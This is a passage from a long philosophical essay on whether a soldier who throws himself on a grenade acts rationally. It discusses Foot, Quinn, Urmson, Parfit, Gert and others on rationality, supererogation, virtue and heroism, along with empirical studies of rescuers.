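2. Rationality has more authority over what we do than any other excellence. Where it conflicts with etiquette or custom, for instance, we should follow it.
3. Rationality is a quality of character, which shapes a person's choices and life as courage or a love of art does.
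4. A quality of character that guides action without regard to whether the action is shameful is itself shameful.
5. So, on a neo-Humean theory, rationality is a shameful quality of character.
6. But a shameful quality cannot be the excellence with the most authority over what we do.
7. So neo-Humean theories are false.

The case for step 4 rests on a comparison with bad advisers. Suppose Pedro envies a colleague and wants to ruin his reputation, and a friend explains how to do it. The friend is vile too, even though he feels no envy. He would also be at fault if he advised Pedro to fake results to get money for valuable research. A person who gives himself such advice seems to have the same fault.

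The argument also works against claim 3, that an act is rational only if no alternative is better for the agent. An adviser who thought only of the farm boy's interests might well have told him to join. Foot argues more generally that if a conflict with moral judgement can discredit one theory of rationality, it can discredit others.

Cázares Blanco thinks the argument fails at step 4. She imagines a greedy businessman who steals the formula for a medicine and then uses an excellent computer program to find the best way to market it. The program isn't vile, because it has no power to question his purposes. Neo-Humeans think of practical reason in the same way, as finding the means to ends that come from our desires.

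She is right about the program, but nobody thinks that its finding a good way to market the medicine is a reason for the businessman to market it. Step 2 gives rationality an authority that no program has. Cázares Blanco replies that a real follower of Hume should reject step 2 as well, since for Hume reason alone moves nobody to act. This is consistent, but it makes "irrational" a much weaker word. If rationality is only skill in finding means, someone who calls the soldier irrational by the standard of self-interest is saying only that covering a grenade is a poor way of looking after oneself. The soldier knew that, and could have admitted it without admitting any fault.

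Kieran Setiya, another philosopher who rejects step 2, tried in 2005 to improve Quinn's argument. Cázares Blanco rejects Setiya's version too, because it assumes that being good at reasoning about means includes being moved to take them. Voorhoeve suggested to Foot that consistency in pursuing one's ends is obviously important to people because the ends are their own. That explains why they should value consistency, but not why it should be decisive when their ends are cruel.

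*Rationality and Goodness* warns against reading too much into Quinn's argument. Foot does not think that moral considerations always override others. A promise gives someone a reason to keep it, but the reason may not be conclusive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two of her examples. A person may break a trivial promise when he unexpectedly gets the chance to do something he has wanted for years, and a soldier in enemy hands may lie to save himself. Foot also thought that neglecting oneself was a defect. So she claims only that no acceptable theory can recommend an act that really would be shameful once everything is taken into account, not that the more self-denying act is always rational.

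This makes it hard to use the argument to defend Urmson's soldier, because taking cover is not shameful. Quinn's argument counts against claim 3 as a general principle, since claim 3 can favour joining the SS. But an egoist could adopt a narrower principle, that it is irrational to accept a great loss for other people unless refusing would be wrong. This principle never recommends anything disgraceful, and it implies that the farm boy was rational and the soldier was not.

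To reject the narrower principle, we need Foot's broader formula that if a theory makes a good action look dubiously rational, that counts against the theory. Most people are surer that the soldier acted well than they are of any principle about how much a person may sensibly give up. But some of them also think he was a magnificent fool, which nobody thinks as easily about the farm boy's refusal, so the argument has less force here. Men who were perfectly rational in the narrower sense would never cover a grenade to save others when they were free to take cover, and if one of them felt an impulse to do it, his good sense would hold him back. It would be strange if the highest practical excellence worked only to restrain people from the acts we most admire.

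### What human beings need

Quinn's argument shows that some theories are wrong, but it doesn't explain why the danger to the other men is a reason for the soldier to do anything. Foot's explanation in *Natural Goodness* begins with plants and animals. An owl needs good night vision, so an owl that sees badly in the dark has a defect. A peacock needs a bright tail to get a mate, but the little patch of blue on a blue tit seems to have no such role, and a blue tit without one is merely unusual. Human beings live by reasoning, making agreements and helping one another. On Foot's view, someone who isn't moved by having made a promise, or by another person's danger, has a defective will, much as the owl has defective sight.

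On this view, practical rationality is reasoning well for the kind of creature one is. *Foot's Natural Goodness and the Good of Nature* quotes Foot's proposal that we see "goodness as setting a necessary condition of practical rationality".

People often read this as a roundabout form of egoism, on which we should be virtuous in order to flourish. *Do the virtues make you happy?* (Nieswandt and Hlobil 2019) sets out the argument that such an egoist would need. Its premises are that an action is rational if and only if it promotes the agent's happiness, that nobody can be happy without living in accordance with human nature, and that vicious acts are incompatible with living that way. It follows that vicious acts are not rational.

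The argument depends on what "happiness" means. If it means personal well-being, including deep satisfactions such as true friendship, then some people can have it without living virtuously. Wagner, for example, enjoyed his life in Brazil. Nieswandt and Hlobil also cite Lisa Tessman, who argues that the traits people need to resist oppression regularly damage their own well-being. If "happiness" just means living in accordance with human nature, then by definition nobody can be happy without living that way, but we have no reason to believe that rational action always promotes happiness in this sense. Peter Geach wrote that men "need virtues as bees need stings", and a honeybee usually dies after stinging a person. A soldier could likewise flourish in this sense by dying bravely, yet lose nearly everything that made his life good for him.

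Nieswandt and Hlobil therefore give up the argument. They propose that flourishing is the standard of good practical reasoning but hardly ever its aim. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house at two, so he sets off at half past one. His reasoning is complete without the thought that promises help human beings to flourish, or that he would like to be a good human being. Facts about flourishing explain why "I promised" is a reason for anybody. We constantly depend on people who neither love us nor have to obey us, and promises let us rely on them.

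They compare how a person's idea of a good life guides him to how wanting a pleasant evening guides a card player. The player chooses a particular card to win, but he plays at all because he wants a pleasant evening. That wish doesn't justify choosing one card over another, though it may be a reason not to play too fiercely. Similarly, the soldier can cover the grenade simply because the others are about to die. Whether he reasons well depends on whether someone whose practical reason was in good order could reason that way. He doesn't have to think about flourishing, his own or anyone else's, so this account doesn't imply that he is dying for a reward.

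### Why be a good specimen?

An egoist may complain that this only renames the problem. Everybody agreed that the soldier acted well. Foot and Quinn have chosen to use "rational" so that acting well counts as rational, much as McDowell used "loss" so that virtue never involves a loss.

There is something in this, because the word "irrational" matters less than Foot sometimes implies. Voorhoeve asked her what good it did to call a man irrational if he coolly calculated his own advantage and cared nothing for morality. She conceded that it might not be exactly the right word, but insisted that such a man fails to recognise something that is a reason. Her disagreement with the egoist is therefore about more than words. The egoist thinks the other men's lives give the soldier a reason to act only so far as saving them is good for him, while Foot thinks they give him a reason apart from his own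 good.

However, Foot's account of human nature can't settle that disagreement without relying on moral judgements. Nieswandt and Hlobil accept that their explanation is partly circular. They are certain that it would be wrong to throw one's dead mother's body into a dumpster, and they infer from this that funerals are part of a flourishing human life, rather than the reverse. They reply that logicians and biologists also have to fit general theories to judgements they already accept, and that nobody can argue from nothing. That is fair, but the circularity means the appeal to flourishing adds little evidence that the soldier was rational, because our confidence in the account of flourishing rests on judgements like the one that he acted well.

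David Copp and David Sobel raise another objection by asking why anyone should care about being a good human being in particular. We don't always want a thing to be good of its kind. Hlobil and Nieswandt, in *Foot without Achilles' Heel*, point out that it makes sense to say of some land mines that they are all defective and that this is how they should be. Urmson's squad would also have wanted the grenade to be defective.

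Hlobil and Nieswandt answer that Foot never tells anyone to aim at being a good specimen. They distinguish a person's reason for doing something from the explanation of why it is a reason. If a man helped me get a job, that is a reason to thank him. If I agreed that it was a conclusive reason and still asked why I should thank him, it would be hard to know what I was asking for. If every reason needed a further reason, the series would never end. They compare this to Lewis Carroll's dialogue in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but keeps asking for one more premise before he will accept the conclusion.

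McDowell points out that a bee cannot ask whether to sting, but human beings can step back from their nature and ask whether to go along with it. Hlobil and Nieswandt reply that this could mean two things. If the soldier asks for a reason to cover the grenade, the answer is still that the others will die otherwise. If he asks why he should believe that their lives are a reason, he is asking for a theory, and a true theory may include facts about human life. He can act well without knowing that theory, as people can argue validly without being able to say what makes an argument valid.

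This is a good reply to Copp and Sobel, but it leaves open whether human nature determines what counts as a reason. Hlobil and Nieswandt say that human nature sets the standard for other human capacities, such as memory, and that we would need some special ground for treating practical reason differently. There may be one, since reasoning about what to do may resemble arithmetic more than eyesight, and a mistake in arithmetic would still be a mistake if nearly every member of a species made it. *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu* argues that Foot and her allies greatly exaggerate the importance of the way we evaluate plants. If they do, Quinn's argument still stands, since none of its steps mentions plants or animals.

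### What the brave act is for

Many eudaimonists hold that flourishing is the only thing that ultimately justifies what we do, and that it consists in exercising virtues such as justice, courage and moderation. *Eudaimonism Without Virtue* (2026) argues that these two views are incompatible. An ultimate end must need no further justification. But just or courageous acts characteristically aim to produce or distribute benefits that are useful for something else, so they can't be the ultimate end.

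The soldier, for example, covers the grenade so that the others can live, and life is worth a great deal because of what people do with it. If people did nothing with their lives but cover grenades for one another, doing so would be pointless. Aristotle remarked that nobody goes to war for the sake of being at war, and that a man who made enemies of his friends in order to have battles would be thoroughly murderous.

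This is a serious objection to the idea that the soldier's act was justified because, in dying, he achieved what all human action is ultimately for. Nieswandt and Hlobil can accept this, because on their account the danger to the others is reason enough for the act, whether or not it served the soldier's own flourishing. But the objection limits what they can say about the standard. If flourishing were only reasoning well, and reasoning well were only reasoning as flourishing people do, the standard would be empty, so a flourishing life has to contain some goods besides virtue.

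Foot named several basic human goods in a 1977 article on euthanasia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that her list included having the support of a family or community, being more or less able to satisfy one's hunger, having hopes for the future, and being able to rest at night. The soldier loses these goods, and his comrades keep them. The virtues matter largely because people need them to have such goods, and Foot thought that places without justice and charity were apt to be wretched, as Sicily was under the Mafia.

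A community where nobody would cover a grenade need not be wretched, because its people could still keep their promises, carry in their wounded and warn one another of danger. So if we judge a human will by what human beings need, the soldier acted on an excellent reason, but a comrade who took cover would not have shown any defect of will.

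## If covering the grenade is rational, is it irrational not to?

The other men in the squad saw the same grenade and could have saved the same lives. If saving those lives was reason enough for the soldier to die, it seems that it was reason enough for the others too, and that anyone who dived for cover acted irrationally. That would be a poor defence of the soldier, because it would imply that everyone else was a fool or a coward.

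Once a soldier is on the grenade, nobody else has any reason to join him. But before that, each man had a chance to cover it himself. If every man in another squad takes cover and some of them die, have the survivors done anything wrong or irrational?

### More than duty

Urmson was asking about duty. He complained that moral philosophers divided acts into duties, wrongs, and acts that don't matter morally, such as choosing mint ice cream over vanilla. Covering the grenade fits none of these groups. It is plainly not wrong, and we admire it too much to say it doesn't matter morally. Archer finds two reasons in Urmson's essay why it is not a duty either. Nobody could reasonably demand it of the soldier, and nobody could blame him for not doing it. Urmson thought that even a superior officer plainly could not decently have ordered it.

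Some heroes do only their duty. A doctor who stays with his patients in a plague-stricken city, when most doctors would run away, is a hero because his duty is so hard. A doctor who volunteers to go there does more than his duty, and so does the soldier who covers the grenade.

Urmson also had a practical reason for not making duty too demanding for ordinary people. He warned, in a passage quoted in *Virtue and Heroism* (Annas, 2016), that if the basic moral code asked for too much, people would stop complying with it altogether. Crisp (2022), in *Can you really do more than what duty requires?*, has the opposite worry, that people have caused a great deal of suffering by accepting low standards that they could easily exceed. This disagreement about the effects of teaching a demanding morality does not settle whether a man who takes cover does wrong, since it may be unwise to demand something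 that people ought to do.

In "Saints and Heroes" (1982), the Glasgow philosopher Elizabeth Pybus denies that any act goes beyond duty. She argues that if our praise for the soldier is moral praise, and not the kind we give to a beautiful dive, we are saying that people ought to be like him. Nobody, she thinks, can sincerely call something a moral ideal and feel no obligation to pursue it. She does not conclude that everyone should jump on grenades, which would be pointless if they all did it at once. Instead, she argues that because we praise the soldier's courage, we all ought to be as brave as is humanly possible for us, though different people need courage for different things. Pybus thinks that someone with agoraphobia who does an elderly neighbour's shopping is just as brave as the soldier.

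Her point about character is good, since it would be odd to admire the soldier and not want to be braver oneself. But she moves too quickly from "I ought to be braver" to "I ought to be as brave as I possibly can". Someone can admire a woman who gives a kidney to a stranger, and resolve to be more generous, without believing that he does wrong by keeping both of his own. *Going Beyond the Call of Duty*, a dissertation on heroes and saints by the religion scholar Andrew Flescher, defends a milder view. A person who repeatedly fails to go beyond duty shows a shortcoming of character for which we can blame him. On this view, a soldier who takes cover once need not be blameworthy.

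### Why the best act might be optional

Pybus's argument is one version of a general problem. In James Dreier's statement of it, which Dorsey quotes, there is every reason from the moral point of view to perform a supererogatory act and no reason not to, so it is hard to see how not performing it could be all right. *Must we be perfect?* (2021) resolves this by giving up supererogation. It argues that belief in supererogation rests on intuitions that other evidence can undercut, and that a theory tying what is good to what we ought to do is simpler.

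The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that "ought" has two uses. "You ought to see the Caravaggio exhibition" recommends something, while "you ought to attend the next faculty meeting" may require it. This distinction seems right, and it means that "he ought to have jumped" could be true as a recommendation and false as a demand. But it does not explain why dying for one's comrades would be recommended rather than required.

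The same problem arises for rationality. Suppose that every reason has a strength, and that an act is rational only if no alternative has stronger reasons behind it. Then if the reasons for covering the grenade are stronger than the reasons for taking cover, it is irrational to take cover, and if they are weaker, it is irrational to jump. Both acts are rational only if the reasons are equally strong, which would be a fluke. If the soldier's reason to save himself were exactly as strong as his reason to save four comrades, it would be irrational to take cover with five at risk and irrational to jump with three. Hardly anyone believes that the rationality of his choice depends on the headcount in this way.

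One solution is that people need only do what is good enough. Dorsey objects that this ignores how much the act requires a person to sacrifice. If taking cover is good enough when four men will die, then staying silent is also good enough when a man with a sore throat could save them by shouting. But he has to shout, and the obvious difference is that he would sacrifice almost nothing by doing so.

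### Justifying and requiring

The philosopher Joshua Gert thinks the mistake is to give each reason only one strength. His *Brute rationality* (2004) distinguishes a reason's requiring strength, which makes it irrational not to act on the reason, from its justifying strength, which makes it rational to do something that would otherwise be irrational. Self-defence is a familiar moral example of the difference. The danger to me may justify my breaking an attacker's arm, but I do nothing wrong if I choose to take the beating.

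Covering a grenade for no reason would be irrational. On Gert's view, the reason to save one's comrades can make it rational without making it irrational to refuse, because that reason can justify far more than it can require.

Gert's *Requiring and justifying* (2003) contends that theories giving each reason a single strength lead to odd results about which reasons are roughly equal. For example, most people think the soldier may either die to save one comrade or decline to, and that the same is true if he would save seven. If each reason has a single strength, his reason to save himself must then be roughly equal to the reason to save one comrade and also to the reason to save seven. But the reason to save seven is much stronger than the reason to save one.

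Parfit explained this differently in *On What Matters* (2011). He distinguished partial reasons, which come from a person's special concern for himself and those close to him, from impartial reasons, which anyone has to care about anybody's well-being. Sidgwick had found no way to decide between his two principles. Parfit thought that partial and impartial reasons can be compared, but only very roughly. On his view, a great loss to others outweighs a small gain to oneself, but in many other cases neither reason is clearly stronger, and a person has sufficient reason to act either way.

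We often make rough comparisons. A judge may think that neither a certain poet nor a certain novelist is the better writer, and she need not change her mind on learning that the poet wrote one more good poem than she had thought. Similarly, the soldier's life could be roughly on a par with one comrade's and also with seven. His comrades may be his closest friends, which would give him partial reasons both to save himself and to save them. If they were recruits he had met that week, his reason to save them would be almost wholly impartial.

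Other philosophers appeal directly to the size of the sacrifice. Archer's *Supererogation, Sacrifice and The Limits of Duty* quotes two of them. James Fishkin says that there are limits to the sacrifice duty can demand of anyone, and that acts beyond those limits are heroic. Samuel Scheffler says that whether duty demands a sacrifice depends on both its size and how much good it would do.

### A life, a hand or a bruise

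We can test these explanations by varying whether the soldier would lose his life, a hand or only get a bruise by covering the grenade, and whether he would save one comrade or seven. To show how Gert's distinction might work, we can use invented numbers. The soldier's own life has a strength of 100, his hand 30 and a bruise 1, while each comrade's life has a justifying strength of 150 and a requiring strength of 5. Covering the grenade is rational if the justifying strength of the lives saved is at least as great as the strength of his loss, which it is in every case. Taking cover is rational if the strength of his loss is at least as great as the requiring strength of those lives, which is 5 for one comrade and 35 for seven.

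| What he would lose | Saving one comrade | Saving seven |
|---|---|---|
| His life | May take cover | May take cover |
| His hand | May take cover | Must cover it |
| A bruise | Must cover it | Must cover it |

These verdicts seem about right, though some people will think that a man should give his hand even to save one comrade. Fishkin's fixed limit cannot produce them. If the limit is below the loss of a hand, the soldier may let seven men die to keep his hand, and if it is above, he must give his hand to save one. Scheffler's version avoids this problem because it weighs the sacrifice against the good it does. Parfit can give the same verdicts by saying that neither side clearly outweighs the other in the three cases where the soldier may take cover.

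Gert would probably not say that rationality requires a man to save seven people, even if doing so would only bruise him. He thinks rational people can do many selfish and immoral things. On that view, a man who lets seven people die to avoid a bruise is wicked but may be rational. This is close to what Foot thought in 1972, and it faces the objection she later made. If saving seven people is a good enough reason to die, it is strange that a rational person could ignore it to avoid a bruise.

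Suppose that two grenades land, one beside a single comrade and the other beside seven, and that the soldier has decided to give his life. He will lose the same whichever one he covers. It seems plain that he should cover the one beside the seven, unless perhaps the single man is his brother. Parfit can easily explain this, because the reasons on both sides are now of the same kind and seven lives clearly outweigh one. The invented numbers give the wrong answer, because the one comrade's life has a justifying strength of 150 and the seven lives have a requiring strength of only 35, so he may save the one. Someone who believes in two strengths can add a rule that reasons of the same kind compare directly. The case suggests that the soldier is free to take cover because the loss would be his own.

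Dorsey thinks that if a person's own loss can free him from a moral requirement, it will free him from too many. In his example, Gus inherits money that he can spend on a car, which would let him see more of his partner, or give to Oxfam, which would save ten lives. Most people think that giving it away would be supererogatory, so his interest in the car justifies not saving ten people. Stan can get the same car only by beating up Jerry and taking his inheritance. Beating Jerry up would be permissible if it were the only way to save ten lives, so the reason not to do it seems to be no stronger than the reason to save ten. Stan's interest in the car would then justify beating Jerry up.

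It is absurd to conclude that a soldier who doesn't cover the grenade is irrational. The argument for this conclusion works only if each moral reason has a single strength. Gert's distinction between a reason's power to justify an act and its power to require one can block the argument. Saving ten people may justify beating someone up without strongly requiring anyone to give up a car, whereas the reason not to beat people up requires large sacrifices.

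Dorsey's own solution is that supererogatory acts are morally but not rationally required. On this view, the men in the squad who took cover acted rationally but immorally. Urmson thought nobody could decently accuse them of immorality, and most people will want to say that they were neither irrational nor immoral.

### "I did my duty"

Urmson thought that if the soldier somehow survived, only a modesty so excessive that it looked false could make him say he had merely done his duty. Annas points out that heroes who survive typically say exactly that. She quotes people who hid Jews from the Nazis and insisted they had done nothing unusual and that anyone would have done the same. Archer adds the case of Wesley Autrey, who jumped onto the New York subway tracks to save a man who had fallen, and got them both into a gap while a train stopped above them. Autrey said afterwards that it was nothing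 spectacular and that he had just seen someone who needed help. Archer also cites John Weidner, who helped Jews escape through the Dutch resistance and was severely beaten by the Gestapo. Weidner said, "I did my duty. That is all."

Annas argues that if Urmson is right, these people do not understand their own acts, are deceiving themselves, or are being hypocritical. We would then be taking them as models while rejecting their account of what they did. She thinks a theory that leaves us in this position is unsatisfactory.

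We cannot accept all of the rescuers' testimony as it stands. "Anyone would have done the same" was false in occupied Europe, where most people did not. The rescuers may have meant that anyone *should* have done the same, but then it is odd that heroes seldom blame people who did less. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that heroes would probably say no if asked whether they expect such acts of everybody. Also, few people like to tell an interviewer that they did more than their duty, even if they believe it.

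The testimony also fits some acts better than others. A rescuer who took in a hunted family ran a terrible risk but might survive, and turning the family away could have led to their deaths. She plausibly had a duty to let them in. Urmson's soldier faces near-certain death, and we can't interview the men who died as he would. So even if Weidner was right about his own duty, it would not follow that everyone in the squad had a duty to jump.

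Archer proposes that when heroes say they had no choice, many are describing their own character rather than a duty. Bernard Williams, an English philosopher, called this kind of limit moral incapacity. A man who says "I can't do that to her" may be physically able to do it and still be telling the truth, because a person with his outlook could not bring himself to do it. Raoul Wallenberg, a Swede who saved Jews in Hungary, said that he had no choice, and that he could never go back to Stockholm without knowing that he had done everything in his power. On Archer's reading, he was describing who he was. He may have had no duty to do so much, and the people who stayed in Stockholm did not fail in their duty.

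This fits "I have no choice" much better than it fits "I did my duty", so it can't explain Weidner. For cases like his, Archer and Michael Ridge suggest that the hero's good character leads him to make a mistake. Someone who cares deeply about other people no longer feels much difference between what he wants and what morality requires, so he doesn't notice that he has done more than he had to. Annas doubts that we should admire people who are confused about their own acts. But a person can be very good at something and still misjudge how much of it others owe, much as brilliant pianists often tell their pupils that a piece is easy.

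Arridge (2025), in *Morality Demands More Of You The Better You Are*, argues that heroic acts are duties for heroes and optional for everyone else, which would make both the heroes and their admirers right. Arridge thinks the strength of the reason a person's own good gives him depends partly on how much he cares about it, and a selfless person cares less about his own good when other people's needs are great. In the invented numbers, a selfless soldier's life might count for 30 instead of 100. The lives of seven comrades, with a requiring strength of 35, would then be enough to oblige him to jump, while the less selfless man beside him could take cover.

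This explains the testimony neatly, but its second assumption is doubtful. It implies that Foot's young smoker has less reason to stop smoking because he doesn't care about his lungs. It also conflicts with Aristotle's picture of the brave man, who knows better than anyone how much his life is worth. He might cover the grenade without thinking that his remaining years gave him any less reason to take cover.

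### Ordinary virtue under fire

Annas introduces her own explanation of heroism by citing a classicist who complained about her students. They thought the real hero of the *Iliad* was Hector, who loves his family and dies defending his city, and not Achilles, the greatest fighter. Annas agrees with the students, at least about ethics. Heroes like Hector need not be exceptional people. She mentions Oskar Schindler, who saved many Jews and was otherwise rather mediocre. Such people have ordinary courage and generosity, but they keep them in circumstances where most people lose theirs. So they are right to say they did nothing special, and we can still admire them, because it is so hard to stay decent when it is dangerous.

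This works well for the villagers of Le Chambon in France, who took in Jewish refugees during the Occupation. They had presumably helped strangers before and kept doing so when it became dangerous. It works less well for the squad, though Annas groups Urmson's soldier with the villagers. She says that people who don't do what heroes do in such circumstances fail to reach even ordinary virtue, although we may be in no position to blame them. But the prudent soldier's courage never extended to throwing himself on grenades, so he loses none of it by taking cover.

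Philosophers disagree about whether virtue ethics, the approach that starts from good character, has any room for acts beyond duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Crisp thinks that Aristotle leaves none. On his reading, a virtuous person does what the situation calls for, and we have a duty both to do this and to be that sort of person. David Heyd also finds no room for such acts, but for a different reason. In *Can Virtue Ethics Account for Supererogation?* (2015), he recalls his earlier conclusion that going beyond duty makes sense only by contrast with duty, which virtue ethics does not treat as basic. He also compares courage with magnificence, Aristotle's virtue of spending large sums well. Only the rich can be magnificent, but courage needs no money, so anyone can aim at it. That makes it harder to say that the soldier had a special kind of courage that the others could not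 be expected to have.

Rebecca Stangl denies that there is only one virtuous thing to do. On her definition, an act is supererogatory if it is virtuous and the person could instead have done something less virtuous that was still virtuous overall and not vicious. Instead of covering the grenade, a man in the squad could shout a warning and drag his neighbour behind a wall. That would be good and fairly brave, though much less than the soldier did.

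Her definition also helps answer the charge of cowardice. A coward lets fear keep him from doing what he has decisive reason to do, and the survivors of a squad in which nobody jumped had no decisive reason to jump. They may have been terrified, and some may be cowards, but taking cover does not show that they are. A man would show cowardice if he were too frightened to shout the warning, or if he stayed behind the wall afterwards while the wounded called for help.

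## What does it mean for a rational agent to choose virtue?

A man who stays behind the wall while the wounded call for help may be a coward, or he may have a broken leg. We have to know why he stays before we can judge him. The same goes for a man who throws himself on a grenade, since he might do it to save the others or to win a medal.

In Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle gives three conditions for acting virtuously. A person must know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a settled character, or "a firm and unchanging state" in the translation quoted in *Reasoning about Wrong Reasons, No Reasons, and Reasons of Virtue* (Badhwar 2014). Aristotle compares this with grammar. A child can write a correct sentence by luck or from dictation without showing that he knows grammar.

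The soldier covers the grenade to save the men beside him, not for the sake of covering grenades or being brave. He chooses the whole action, including its purpose, for its own sake, and he doesn't do it to get anything further for himself.

The third condition, a settled character, is stricter than claim 1. Even a timid man can satisfy claim 1 if he surprises himself by covering a grenade for a brave man's reason. But such a character need not be flawless. Badhwar points out that Aristotle's generous man sometimes gives too much or too little and regrets it, and that Aristotle describes people who are cowards in war but face losing money with confidence. So a soldier can be brave under fire and still put off telling his father bad news.

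Annas explains how people acquire such a character by comparing virtue to a practical skill. Beginners copy other people and follow simple instructions. With practice they come to understand the reasons for the instructions and can handle situations the instructions did not cover. Someone who learns generosity by writing cheques has to learn that a friend may need his time instead, and that a condescending gift isn't generous. A learner's feelings also come to support what she does. How brave someone is depends on how readily she responds to reasons for acting bravely, not on how often she has had to.

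A soldier cannot practise covering live grenades, but can spend years practising how to notice when others are in trouble and help them while afraid. Aristotle noticed that the comparison between virtue and skill has a limit. A builder who deliberately builds a crooked wall may still be a good builder, but someone who deliberately cheats is not just. This is because virtue includes caring about its purpose, while a skill is an ability its owner may choose not to use.

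### Is he thinking about his own goodness?

If the soldier has spent years cultivating his character because a virtuous life is the best life for him, his concern for the others can look like concern for himself. D'Souza (2018), in *The Self-Absorption Objection and Neo-Aristotelian Virtue Ethics*, examines the objection that modern theories building on Aristotle make a person's own eudaimonia his ultimate reason for acting virtuously, and that someone who helps others for that reason isn't virtuous at all.

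The natural reply to the charge of self-absorption is that the soldier thinks about the men beside him. Facts about human flourishing may explain why their danger is a reason to act, as Nieswandt and Hlobil argue, but he need not think about those facts. D'Souza accepts this reply as an account of what moves the soldier at that moment, but asks why the soldier acquired this character and why he keeps it. If the answer is that it is good for him, his reason for having that character is still self-absorbed.

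D'Souza considers three defences. Annas argues that a beginner cannot be using virtue as a means to happiness, because he doesn't yet know what happiness consists in. Someone brought up to think happiness means being rich may change his mind as he becomes a better person. D'Souza answers that a person can pursue his own good without a clear idea of it, much as someone can set out to make his fortune before choosing a trade. Annas also argues that with experience a person stops thinking about his own virtue, as an expert pianist stops thinking about which key to press. But she expects a virtuous person to be able to stand back and justify his way of life by his own happiness. D'Souza sees no reason why a motive that would be objectionable in the moment of action should be harmless in the background.

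Mark LeBar, another philosopher in this tradition, distinguishes two standpoints. When I deal with another person, her dignity is my reason not to harm her. When I consider my life as a whole, I can ask why I should be someone who cares about her dignity, and the answer is that I cannot live well otherwise. LeBar thinks these are separate questions with separate answers. D'Souza objects that the last answer is still about my own happiness. He adds that the two standpoints conflict, because my happiness has special importance from one and no more importance than anyone else's from the other.

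Christopher Toner thinks egoism is wrong because it misrepresents a person's place in the world. On his view, a virtuous person aims at his own perfection, not his own welfare. He seeks the life that is best for him *to live*, which need not be the life that is best *for him*. This suits the soldier better than the other two defences because it doesn't require him to be better off. But D'Souza asks why a person should make his own virtue his ultimate aim when other people's virtue is just as valuable. If another man kicked the grenade into a ditch, a soldier who wanted the others to live would be relieved, but one bent on perfecting himself would have missed his chance.

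D'Souza sometimes moves too quickly from what justifies a character to what motivates the person who has it. People can know that friends are good for them without choosing friends for that reason, and we can test this by asking what they would do if a friendship stopped being good for them. The soldier faces this test when the grenade lands. If he had been brave only for his own good, he would no longer have a reason to be brave. If he covers the grenade knowing what he is losing, his own good was not his ultimate aim. So the objection doesn't apply to him, but it does count against any theory on which everyone's ultimate reason must be their own eudaimonia.

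D'Souza proposes giving up that theory. Drawing on the Aristotle scholars Richard Kraut and Jennifer Whiting, he suggests that a virtuous person's ultimate end is human goodness, with no special preference for his own. He leaves the full defence to later work. The proposal easily explains why the soldier covers the grenade, but it makes it hard to see why the others may take cover, since their permission to do so seemed to depend on the loss being their own. Whiting also bases concern for others on the goodness of their characters, but we would think less of a soldier who stopped to ask whether the recruits were good men. It may be enough to say that a person has reason to care about his own good and about other people's, and that neither reason derives from the other.

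### Can anyone choose in two seconds?

Aristotle says choice involves deliberation, and that what we do on the spur of the moment is voluntary but not chosen. If so, a man who covers a grenade within two seconds cannot meet the second condition. But in his discussion of courage, Aristotle says it is braver to be fearless in a sudden alarm than in a foreseen danger. A man can prepare for a foreseen danger by calculating, but his response to a sudden one has to come from his character. On this view, the speed of the soldier's act makes it better evidence of courage.

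Arpaly and the philosopher Timothy Schroeder have argued that people can act for reasons without deliberating. Deliberating is something we do, and we usually do it for a reason, for example because a decision is important. If nobody could act for a reason without deliberating first, a person would have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and before that deliberate about whether to do that, and would never get started. So people must sometimes act for reasons without deliberating first. This seems true of ordinary life too. A man who catches a toddler as she slips off a chair doesn't weigh anything, but if someone asks why he grabbed her, "she was falling" is a true and complete answer.

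A sceptic may suspect that people invent such answers afterwards. Badhwar discusses an experiment in which 80 per cent of passers-by helped a man who seemed injured to pick up his books, but only 15 per cent did so when a loud lawnmower was running nearby. Presumably none of the helpers would have said that they helped because it was quiet. Badhwar replies that quiet may make it easier to notice someone's need or act on it, but the need is still the reason for helping. She also cites experiments in which people who habitually judge behaviour as honest or dishonest could tell the two apart even when another task took up all their attention. Quick responses can therefore draw on concerns that a person has developed over years.

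For *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought*, Rand and Epstein (2014) collected press interviews with recipients of the Carnegie Medal, which goes to civilians in the United States and Canada who risk their lives to an extraordinary degree to save someone for whose safety they are not responsible. They found 51 statements in which medallists explained their decisions and removed as much as they could about what the rescuers had done. Then 312 people recruited online rated statements from 1 (intuitive and fast) to 7 (reasoned and slow). For comparison, the set also included 25 statements by people describing a time when they had followed their intuition and 25 by people describing a time when they had reasoned carefully.

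The rescuers' statements averaged 2.61, about the same as the intuitive statements (2.84) and far below the careful ones (6.23). A text-analysis program found words about restraint in about 14 per cent of the rescuers' statements, 8 per cent of the intuitive ones and 40 per cent of the careful ones.

Most of the rescuers seem to have had some time to think. Another 106 people read descriptions of the emergencies and estimated how long each rescuer had before it would have been too late. In 36 of the 51 cases the typical estimate was at least a minute, and the rescuers with more time did not sound more deliberate.

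Rand and Epstein point out that some rescuers may have been more willing than others to give interviews, that newspapers chose what to print, and that people may misremember or misdescribe what they were thinking. The study also included only people who had tried to help. Those who ran away might say they acted without thinking too, so the results don't show that most people's first impulse is to help.

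One of the rescuers, Kermit Kubitz, was 60 when he saw a man stab a 15-year-old girl in a bakery. He went for the attacker, who stabbed him too. Kubitz called it instinct, but he also said he thought that he had to get the man out of the door and that "this guy could kill me, too." So he was aware of both a reason to act and a reason not to. He knew what he was doing and why, so his speed doesn't count against calling the act rational.

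Rand and Epstein's explanation of their findings is more troubling. They suggest that people get into the habit of helping because it usually benefits them in daily life, then carry the habit into rare situations where it doesn't, such as the soldier's. But even if that is how the soldier came to care about other people, he may now care about them for their own sakes, as someone who learned the piano to please his mother may now love music. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations of real-world extraordinary altruists* (2023) supports the idea that people who make such sacrifices care more about others. It covers 347 people who had made rare sacrifices for others, including 27 Carnegie rescuers. They differed from ordinary people most in valuing other people's outcomes more highly.

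### Men who have done it

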